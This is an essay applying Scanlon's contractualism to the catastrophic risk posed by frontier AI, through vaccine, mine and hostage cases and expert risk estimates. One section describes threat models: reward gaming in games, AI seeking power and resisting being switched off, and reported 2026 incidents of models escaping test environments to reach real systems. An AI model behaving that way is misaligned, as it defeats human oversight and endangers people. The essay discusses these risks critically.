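# Can imposing catastrophic risk from frontier AI be justified to the people exposed?

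## What does it take to justify a risk to someone?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Some people within the companies and states that develop it say the work may end in a catastrophe in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control. Hardly anyone exposed to that danger has had a say in it. The moral theory that bears most directly on whether developers could justify the danger to the people exposed is contractualism, which the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Philosophers have published little that applies this view to AI, so most of the groundwork comes from their long debates about how it handles vaccines,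 traffic and buried mines.

A risk can be good overall and still be hard to justify to someone exposed to it. Suppose a policy gives a thousand people one extra year of life each and takes forty years from one other person. The total rises by 960 years. An official could cite that figure to defend the policy to a parliament, but it would be odd to offer it to the person who loses forty years, because she gets none of the gain. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, think the total is the only justification there could be. John Rawls replied that utilitarians ignore "the separateness of persons," meaning that each of us has one life and a gain in someone else's does not make up for a loss in ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* places this reply at the root of the disagreement.

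Contractualism, as Scanlon means it, is about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets choosing the name because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. Asking the public, even through a vote, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to pass the contractualist test. Whether the people exposed must actually agree is a separate question.

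### Jones in the transmitter room

Scanlon's best-known example shows how the test works. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) reproduces the original passage. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and keeps giving him very painful shocks. Rescuing him requires switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching and that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. The question is whether they should wait until the match ends.

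The test starts with a candidate principle, by which Scanlon means a claim that certain considerations are reason enough for anyone to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The research organisation Rethink Priorities tries out four on this case:

- do whatever would make things go best;
- do whatever would help the most people;
- prevent serious harm, unless preventing it brings misfortune on others;
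- prevent serious harm to some people, even at the price of minor inconvenience to many.

Only the last of these clearly requires the rescuers to act now.

A complaint is an objection that one person can make to a principle on their own behalf, and its strength depends on how much the principle burdens them. Jones can object to any principle that lets the rescuers wait, because it could leave him in severe pain for as much as an hour. His complaint doesn't settle the matter by itself, because almost every principle burdens someone. The complaints against the alternative also matter. If the rescuers cut the transmission, each viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football.

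The next step is to compare these burdens using the Greater Burden Principle, which Suikkanen (2019) sets out in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Under this principle, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of the burden it puts on you when every alternative would put a much greater burden on somebody else. Jones's burden is much greater than any viewer's. No viewer can therefore reasonably reject the principle that gets him out, while he can reasonably reject the ones that leave him there, so the rescuers must turn off the transmitter.

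In Scanlon's original theory, the size of the audience did not matter, because the man's hour of pain was compared with each viewer's loss separately. If ten million viewers each miss fifteen minutes of football, they lose 2.5 million hours in total, or about 285 years, but each viewer's own loss is still only fifteen minutes. The theory did not let the viewers combine their losses into one large complaint. Philosophers call combining losses in this way aggregation.

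Bertram, for one, doubted that most people share Scanlon's verdict. A reader replying to him made what I think most philosophers would recognise as the better objection:

Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, so someone who cares more about preventing harm than providing benefits would rescue him even if they had no objection to adding up harms and benefits across people. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, avoids this complication with a choice between saving one person's life and sparing a large number of people a minor headache, so that there is harm on both sides. Few people accept that enough headaches outweigh the life, but anyone who adds up harms across people must.

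### What can go into a complaint

Complaints have to be personal. Derek Parfit, one of Scanlon's main critics, quotes him as holding that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection". Nobody can reasonably reject a principle because the world would contain less happiness or beauty under it. Taken strictly, this means that people can complain about human extinction only because of what it does to particular people, not because the end of the species is a loss to the universe.

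Scanlon bases personal complaints on what he calls generic reasons, which draw on "commonly available information about what people have reason to want" rather than on one person's unusual preferences. These reasons attach to a position that anyone might occupy, such as being trapped, watching, or living near the plant. A fan who would rather lose a finger than miss a penalty shoot-out therefore has no stronger complaint than the viewer next to him.

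A person's complaint can also rest on more than lost well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. Someone ends up equally badly off under each rule, but the person who loses under the racial rule can also object to what it implies about their standing.

The burdens of a principle also include the general effects of living under it, which go well beyond those of a single act. In an example from Parfit, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Almost nobody believes Grey must do so, even though White has the stronger complaint if we count only those years. Scanlon answers that under a principle requiring the donation, everyone, including White the day after the operation, would keep their organs only until someone else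 could use them better. People have strong reason to want what John Stuart Mill called security, the justified confidence that others will not do certain things to them. Even someone whom a gamble never harms may therefore have had good reason to want assurance that others would not take that gamble with their life.

Whether a risk can be justified also depends on how often it is repeated. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, observes that the chance of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for a driver to consider, but the same chance repeated over thousands of trips can matter to the authority that writes the traffic rules.

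### When numbers count

A flat ban on aggregation is hard to accept in a case that goes back to John Taurek. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer faces death, so their complaints tie when compared one by one, and the lifeguard might as well toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. Most people think she should go to the five instead.

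In 1998, Scanlon answered that if the lifeguard ignored the numbers, any one of the five could object that she was acting as though he were not there. Michael Otsuka replied that this gives no individual swimmer a sufficient personal reason to reject a principle. Scanlon now agrees, and also says he was wrong to bar aggregation altogether. In his new account, still only an individual can reject a principle, but that individual must weigh everyone else's reasons, not just the strongest one. The lone swimmer's reason to be rescued is balanced by that of one of the five. The reasons of the other four remain, so the lone swimmer cannot reasonably reject a principle that sends the boat to the five. Any one of the five can reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the one, because a companion's reason already balances the lone swimmer's.

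This works neatly when everyone stands to lose the same thing. When the losses differ, we need to know how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance a death, and Scanlon admits that he knows of no satisfactory general account. He still concludes that Jones should be rescued. Even if the television company had promised its viewers an uninterrupted match, Jones's pain would be reason enough to break the promise, and the viewers would then have no claims to add up. The company should, however, consider the number of viewers when it schedules routine maintenance. Many lesser losses can together make it unreasonable for someone to reject a principle, but they can still never together be the ground for rejecting one, since no one bears the combined loss.

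Parfit thinks it is a mistake to consider only single people's reasons. In one of his cases, Blue and a number of other people each face a hundred days of pain. We can either spare Blue all hundred days or spare everyone, including Blue, ten days. Blue's complaint about losing the full cure is far stronger than anyone else's complaint about losing ten days of relief, so if we compare only individual complaints, we should cure Blue, however many others there are. Parfit calls that clearly false. He thinks cases like Jones's persuade us because the person we help would otherwise be much worse off than the others, and that we can give extra weight to the worst off while still adding up different people's complaints. Scanlon is inclined to accept that how badly off someone would be affects the strength of their reason, but he does not accept that groups can have complaints.

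The dispute over pooling complaints matters less for the people exposed to catastrophic risk from frontier AI than for those who would benefit from it. Each person who would die in a catastrophe has as strong a complaint as anyone can have, without adding anyone else's. The strength of the complaints on the other side depends on what AI would bring. If it brought only more convenient software, its users would be in the position of the football viewers. If it brought a cure for diseases that will otherwise kill people, some of those people would have a life-and-death complaint against holding back, and the case would look more like the two rocks.

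### Why risk is hard

When the rescuers decide, they know that Jones is already in pain. With most dangerous activities, nobody knows in advance who will suffer, or whether anyone will. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that such risks are ordinary, since the brakes may fail on the way to work or an appliance may short-circuit and start a fire.

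The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits greatly from his own car and other people's. One morning, as he walks his dog, a driver who has done nothing wrong kills him. Bob would have been better off if nobody had driven. His complaint is that he died early, while other people would complain about longer journeys and emptier shops if nobody drove. If we compare the complaints this way, Bob's is stronger, and driving is wrong. The same argument applies to nearly every useful activity, because each will kill someone over enough people and enough years. Suikkanen notes that critics have run it against aviation and bridge building.

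A contractualist could accept the result and condemn all of it, but few do. Another option is to limit the theory to harm that is certain to occur and leave risk to the utilitarians. But nearly all real harmful conduct is risky rather than certain to cause harm, so the theory would then cover very little. The more promising course is to ask *when* Bob makes his complaint, and contractualists disagree about the answer.

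On the **ex ante view**, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospect, meaning the possible outcomes of a policy for them and the probability of each, before anyone knows the result. Someone exposed to a one-in-a-million chance of death can complain only about that chance, even when it is certain that somebody will die.

On the **ex post view**, the strength of a complaint depends on what people would suffer in the outcomes that could occur. If a policy will kill somebody, that person's complaint has the full weight of a death, whoever they turn out to be and however unlikely they were to be the victim.

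Ex ante and ex post comparisons can reach opposite verdicts, as a made-up example shows. An infection is about to make each of a million people miserable for a month, though it will kill none of them. A health authority can vaccinate everyone, without asking them individually. The vaccine always works, but it will kill one person, and nobody can tell in advance who that will be. Everyone has forty years left to live. Ex ante, each person trades a certain month of illness for a one-in-a-million chance of losing forty years, an expected loss of about 21 minutes. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably reject that. Ex post, one person loses forty years, while the largest complaint on the other side is a month of illness. If complaints are compared one by one, the death outweighs each illness, and the authority must withhold the vaccine.

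Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 and has since moved towards the ex ante view. Both have serious arguments behind them. The ex ante view is appealing because it favours policies that improve everyone's prospects, while the ex post view is supported by the thought that a victim's death is no less bad because it was improbable.

Two simpler ways of judging the vaccine don't rely on complaints of this kind. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and adds up the results for everyone. A million months of illness come to about 83,000 years, against forty years of lost life. Even if a year of illness were only a hundredth as bad as a year of life lost, preventing the illness would be worth 833 years of life, far more than the forty lost. A strict right against being endangered without consent would instead rule out the vaccine, because the programme exposes a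 million people to the risk of a deadly reaction without their agreement. But the same right would also forbid the authority from driving its vans to the clinic, since driving endangers other people without their consent.

Here the cost-benefit analyst and the ex ante contractualist agree, and James sees a dilemma in that. If contractualists allow ex post objections, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they consider only prospects, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis, and when everyone faces the same odds, it may not differ at all. The two views diverge if a blood test shows that the reaction will kill Ann and the authority has no way to leave her out of the programme. The analyst still recommends the vaccine, because the figures are still 83,000 years of illness against forty years of life. But Ann's chance of death has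 risen from one in a million to a certainty, so an ex ante contractualist who had approved of the vaccine would now have to tell the authority to stop.

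## What are people being exposed to, and for what?

The health authority in the vaccine example knew that its vaccine would kill exactly one person in a million. Nobody knows the risk from frontier AI that precisely. Anyone judging that risk has to rely on arguments about how a catastrophe might happen and guesses about its probability, some of them from the people building the AI.

### How AI could kill people

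Experts worry about two broad paths to catastrophe, as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it.

One danger is misuse. Few people know how to make a dangerous new virus or shut down a country's power grid, and hardly any of them want to kill millions. An AI system that supplied the expertise would make such an attack possible for a small group. It is unclear how much today's systems add to this danger. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that attackers still face practical obstacles in producing the weapons themselves.

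Loss of control could arise from the way AI systems are trained. Developers run a system on a task, score the result and adjust the system to score better next time, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe two ways this can go wrong. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded a system for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. In another game, a system learned to pick up shields as protection from monsters and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

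Such mistakes are harmless in a game. The worry is that a system that can plan and act better than people will acquire slightly wrong goals in the same way. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, even proving theorems, so the system might try to secure them and stop people from interfering, even if nobody had given it a hostile aim. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, warns that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

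Critics reply that engineers decide what they build, and that unleashing a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle but doubt it is enough, since a system might behave well throughout testing and become dangerous only after release. Other critics argue that developers could build very capable AI that has no goals of its own. Bales and colleagues offer the whole argument as plausible rather than proven.

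In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as PBS reported. These incidents fell far short of a takeover, but they made loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction.

### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought that OpenAI's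 staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". His criticism of the safety work at both companies was that it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

People still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at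 OpenAI and was about to join its board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment methods improved. In that case, he wrote, "most people could die", as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and that critics accused it and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations. Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares, so the accusation fits him badly. It is harder to rule out for people who stayed. Whatever their motives, and whether or not 10% is the right figure, Hubinger's statement means Anthropic cannot defend itself to the people exposed by saying that nobody there saw the danger coming.

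### What the percentages measure

Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human within ten years. Hinton puts the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). But he also told the BBC in September that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

In a September 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well", with no date for either (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). In an earlier interview, reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. He was counting failures of people, organisations and states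 as well as failures of the AI. Most people might survive some of those disasters, so his 25% is not a one-in-four chance of being killed.

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Even without the most extreme tenth, the answers range from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10% with much less spread, but he thinks the models largely echo what people have written, so their agreement is weak evidence.

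*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate method, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert estimated probabilities only for the ones they knew about. For each of these risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

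More than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy each counted as a catastrophic outcome, so the threshold was far lower than extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that threshold. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts instead assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, both estimates fell to about 12%, and the estimate for AI pursuing goals in conflict with people's fell from about 17% to 9%. All 24 estimates stayed at 5% or above.

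These figures do not add up to one overall probability, because a single disaster could fall under several categories. They are also a poor guide to any one person's chance of dying. A million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive, so if a disaster that killed exactly that many had a 21% chance of happening, an average person's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 40,000. A 10% chance of extinction gives everyone a 1-in-10 chance of death, which is about 4,000 times as high, and that difference matters greatly on the ex ante view.

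Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a study like theirs may be unusually worried. They also mention tournaments in which forecasters put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, though under a stricter definition of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths.

### Do the numbers deserve any weight?

None of these percentages comes from counting past cases. Insurers can price fire cover because houses burn down every year, and astronomers can work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth because they know the laws that govern its path. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a theory precise enough to replace one. Some of the sceptics discussed in *Why They Disagree* (2025) conclude that giving any probability is a mistake. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform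 policy*, describe such figures as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments have to set priorities and also give little attention to the risk of alien invasion.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

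Hinton partly agrees with the sceptics. He told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, complaining that Hinton's number is not scientific just because a scientist came up with it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) that Hinton replied he was only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen, not making a prediction. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

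The science writer Philip Ball thinks in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that arguing about the numbers already concedes too much. In his view, the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its people as geniuses whose creations the rest of us cannot understand. That is a good reason to examine the industry's claims more closely, but it does not show that the danger is small.

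Many of the most frightening scenarios involve AI that improves itself faster and faster. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026), a mathematician, grants that AI can now improve parts of its own machinery, but he sees no sign that it can keep the process going without people. He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory, where scientists have produced many of the components of a cell but still cannot get them to sustain one another.

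Even if Klainerman is right, people would not be safe, because a terrorist does not need AI that improves itself. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of merely human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

Cappelen and colleagues ask sceptics to explain how humanity would survive, and identify four main ways it could. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, or humanity might ban it before it does. Failing that, powerful AI might have goals that lead it to leave us alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing even when the others have already failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A very low estimate requires much more confidence in each. For the chance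 to be one in a million, each would have to work about 97% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues consider a timescale of thousands of years and count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction, so their model does not support Hubinger's figure for the next decade.

When we judge developers, we should exclude one of the four safeguards, the possibility of a ban. A company deciding whether to build cannot justify its decision by the chance that someone will ban it from doing so. Without that safeguard, the same assumptions give a risk of 12.5%.

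Sceptics are right that there is no reliable way to tell a 5% risk from a 15% one, but that is no more reason to say 0.001% than to say 10%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) proposes judging the quality of the evidence instead of assigning exact probabilities, and treating weak evidence as a reason to look for more, for instance through independent risk assessments. A developer who did neither could say little to someone who asked how large the danger was.

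### Who is exposed, who decides, and for what

Extinction would kill the developers and their families along with people who have never used a computer, but far fewer people have the power to decide. A few companies choose what to build and how fast, and governments can restrain them. The experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues note that the same split exists for aircraft and medicines, but there binding standards and liability law protect the public, and these barely exist for AI.

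Sharing the danger may show that developers are sincere, but it does not justify their choice to anyone else. Elon Musk, whose company builds frontier AI, has said that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He can accept that risk for himself, but other people exposed to it may not.

The benefits developers have in mind are large and mostly still to come. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years (Fortune, 2025). The loss taught Amodei how much a few years' delay can matter, and he thinks only AI can solve biological problems too complex for people. Others hope AI will make manufacturing more efficient and help with climate change (TechRadar, *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*).

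Whether developers can justify building also depends on what else they could do. There are three broad options:

- Build at full speed, with whatever safety work fits the schedule.
- Build more slowly and do more safety work, so that the benefits arrive later and some people die waiting for them.
- Do not build. People would keep the AI they have and make nothing more capable, at least until they knew how to control it.

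Developers have taken some steps to slow down, but no company can bring about the last option alone. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a global ban that would bind every relevant company and government. The Delphi figures give some indication of what extra safety work might achieve if developers do go ahead. The experts thought that modest efforts would nearly halve the two largest risks but eliminate none.

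People already live with dangers that others impose on them, and some of those are easy to justify. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 1 in 7,000 of the world's population. Over ten years, that is about 1 in 700, or 0.14%. Hubinger's 10% estimate for AI is about seventy times as high.

Risks differ in size and in whether they are independent or shared. A risk is independent when each person's outcome is determined separately, as with drivers on different roads, and shared when one event determines the outcome for everyone. The table compares AI with three familiar risks, using rough figures.

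| | Frontier AI | Road traffic | Mass vaccination | A nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk to each person | Disputed, from far below 1% to over 10% within a decade | About 1 in 7,000 a year of death, as a world average | About one severe allergic reaction per million doses, and very few deaths | For people living nearby, US regulators aim for less than about 1 in 2 million a year of prompt death from an accident |
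| Independent or shared | Shared by everyone | Mostly independent | Independent, unless a batch is faulty | Shared by people in the area |
| Known or guessed probability | Guessed | Known from records | Known from trials and monitoring, though very rare effects emerge late | Calculated from engineering models, with few accidents to check them against |
| Compensation for victims | Impossible after extinction, with nobody left to pay or receive it | Usually available from insurers, at least in rich countries | Available in many countries through public schemes | Available, though the law often caps it |
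| Benefit to those exposed | Possibly very large, but uncertain and unequal | Nearly everyone benefits, though not equally | Direct protection for most people vaccinated | Electricity, though people far away get it with less danger |

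## Is a risk justified when everyone's prospects improve?

Road traffic and mass vaccination kill people every year. The usual defence of both is that nearly everyone they endanger can expect to gain. A developer who hopes AI will cure diseases could similarly argue that it might kill people, but that their prospects are better with it than without it. Ex ante contractualism tries to work out when this argument is good enough.

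A person's complaint against a policy is the amount by which its expected value for them falls short of what they could expect under an alternative. The expected value is found by multiplying the value of each outcome for that person by its probability and adding the results, so it already sets the chance of benefit against the chance of harm. Someone who can expect more from the policy than from any alternative has no complaint, even though the policy may kill them. A complaint is no stronger when other people share it. The policy to choose is the one whose strongest individual complaint is weakest.

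### How contractualists came to count prospects

Scanlon at first thought that better prospects for everyone were not enough to justify a risk. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried quotes a 1982 essay in which he imagined a principle that any self-interested person would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. He thought that if the losers under this principle did extremely badly, and nobody would do nearly as badly under some other principle, the losers could still reasonably complain, however sensible the gamble had looked beforehand. In 1998 he judged risky activities in the same way, from "the standpoint of someone who is seriously injured".

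He saw that this might forbid too much. As Suikkanen notes, he tried to allow useful but dangerous activities by appealing to a reasonable level of precautions. Aaron James replies in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that this doesn't help an ex post contractualist, because the complaint of those who would bear the burden of further precautions will not outweigh somebody's early death.

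James therefore recommended in 2012 that contractualists compare expected outcomes. Scanlon (2013) changed his mind in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, while answering an objection to his account of responsibility. He traced the problem to how his theory handled risk and argued that we should *sometimes* count a risk of harm ex ante, which is a much weaker claim than that only prospects matter. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also defended the ex ante view but doubted that it could provide a complete ethics of risk.

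The version that critics now discuss most comes from Frick (2015), *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018), who argues against Frick's view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, reports that Scanlon credited an earlier draft of Frick's article when he changed his position.

### A million children and three vaccines

In Frick's central cases, a virus will kill a million children unless a health authority vaccinates them, and the authority must pick one vaccine for all of them. Rüger adds illustrative values of 0 for death, 8 for life with one paralysed leg and 10 for life in full health.

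| | What happens | Expected well-being of each child |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child lives, but with one leg permanently paralysed | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children live in full health, and 1,000 children whom the doctors can already name die | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

Every child can expect 1.99 less under Vaccine 1 than under Vaccine 2, and no child has a complaint against Vaccine 2. So the authority should choose Vaccine 2, even though it can expect about a thousand deaths and be practically certain of at least one.

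Most children lose 2 if they get Vaccine 1 instead of Vaccine 3. But each of the thousand named children loses 8 under Vaccine 3, since they would have lived with a paralysed leg under Vaccine 1. Their complaint is four times as strong as anyone else's, so the authority must choose Vaccine 1 and leave a million children with a paralysed leg. The difference is even larger between Vaccines 2 and 3, where most children lose 0.01 under Vaccine 2 and each named child loses 9.99 under Vaccine 3.

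On the ex ante view, the ranking is therefore Vaccine 2, then Vaccine 1, then Vaccine 3. A cost-benefit analyst who adds up well-being gets 9.99 million for both Vaccine 2 and Vaccine 3, and 8 million for Vaccine 1. An ex post contractualist would choose Vaccine 1 over either of the others. Only the ex ante view puts Vaccines 2 and 3 at opposite ends of the ranking, and many people share Frick's sense that the two should be ranked differently. Giving Vaccine 3 means telling the parents of particular children that their children will die.

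### The argument from one child

Frick supports the ranking by thinking about a single patient, whom Suikkanen calls Clara. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. If Clara were the only child at risk, and we cared only about her interests, we should want her to have Vaccine 2 rather than Vaccine 1.
2. We could justify that choice to her even if she turned out to be unlucky, because it was the best choice for her on the evidence we had.
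3. Vaccinating a million children is a million choices like Clara's, made side by side. The presence of the other children gives her no new objection.
4. So we can justify Vaccine 2 to every child, and we could not justify Vaccine 1 to any of them.

Frick draws the general lesson that we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected value than any other option does. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle. Rüger calls the argument "very seductive" but tries to refute it.

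The first premise is plausible when the risk is one in a thousand, but becomes less so as the risk grows. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and full health is worth 10, expected value favours any vaccine with less than a 20% chance of killing the child. Few parents would accept a 19% chance of death to save a leg. Perhaps 8 is too low a value for such a life. Or perhaps a sensible guardian gives the worst outcome more weight than its probability alone would, in which case expected value is the wrong measure of what is good for Clara. Contractualists can say that it is unreasonable to refuse every tiny risk, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests they might in the case of driving. It would be much harder to say this about refusing a one-in-ten risk, which is the level that some of Anthropic's own staff attach to AI.

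Choosing a gamble for Clara also differs from letting her choose it. In the version Suikkanen reports, Clara picks the vaccine herself, so she has nobody to blame. An authority that picks it for her can say only that she would have been sensible to choose it herself. Whether that can replace her agreement is a separate question.

The third premise is the most disputed. Opponents say that the other children do make a difference, because with a million of them someone is sure to die, and this strengthens that child's complaint. Frick finds it odd that, if Clara has no complaint when she alone takes a good gamble and loses, she should gain one because some other child would have died had she lived. He thinks the reply implicitly brings back aggregation by combining the complaints of different people across different possible outcomes. He seems to be right about Vaccine 2 as he describes it,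 because the vaccine works or fails for each child independently, so no child dies in another's place and no child's health depends on Clara's death.

### Does it matter that nobody knows who will die?

The ex ante view is harder to accept when someone is already certain to be harmed and we just don't know who. In Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's case of the unexploded mine, a hundred labourers are about to till a field containing one mine, and one of them is certain to hit it and be seriously injured. Only you can clear the field, but if you do, you will certainly catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer faces a 1% chance of a harm ten times as great as yours, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. The ex ante view therefore permits you to leave the mine there.

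Most people think you should get up. Reibetanz Moreau argues that a person's name is not morally relevant information. We know there is a victim in the field, and not knowing which labourer it is gives us no reason to shrink that victim's complaint to a hundredth of its size. James replies that this is a case of easy rescue, in which each labourer's serious danger defeats your appeal to a mild illness without any discounting. That gets the right result, but it sets aside, for this case, the discounting that defines the view.

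Rüger raises the same worry with a fourth vaccine. Like Vaccine 3, it will fail for a thousand children with a particular gene. Doctors have tested everyone, but the computer crashed before anyone saw the results. The same children will die as under Vaccine 3, and for the same reason, but on the available evidence each child's prospects are as good as under Vaccine 2. So the ex ante view forbids Vaccine 3 but permits the fourth vaccine, and the only reason for the difference is the computer crash.

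In his other case, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. One box is ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are thick enough to stop a bullet, but flying splinters will disfigure the hostages inside and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. But suppose the boxes are opaque and not even the hostages know who is where. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.52 if the villain shoots at the 25 and 9.62 if he shoots at the one. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box.

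The choice depends on the number of hostages. With 20, the same calculation favours saving the person in the ordinary box. With 21 the options tie, and with 22 or more that person dies. Yet the splinters do no more damage to any one hostage when there are 26 boxes than when there are 20. Rüger thinks contractualism was meant to prevent exactly this trade, in which one person dies so that many others can avoid something fairly minor. Frick could accept the result, since he describes his view as a way of counting numbers without aggregating. He could add that every hostage, asked in advance, would want the same choice. Both replies are consistent, but neither makes it easier to give the order that leads to this person's death.

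One repair is to count facts that nobody knows. In a case that Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can save millions of people from a deadly pathogen in only two ways. The first would make Bob Johnson of Florida lose a leg. The second would spread dust over forty million Californians, exactly one of whom has a gene that makes the dust fatal. As far as anyone knows, each Californian has a one-in-forty-million chance of death. But Steuwer points out that the carrier of the gene is a particular living person whom the dust is certain to kill. Steuwer concludes that this person's complaint should count in full and that Bob should lose his leg. If a truly random roulette wheel picked the victim instead, nobody would be certain to die until it stopped, and Steuwer would permit the government to spin it.

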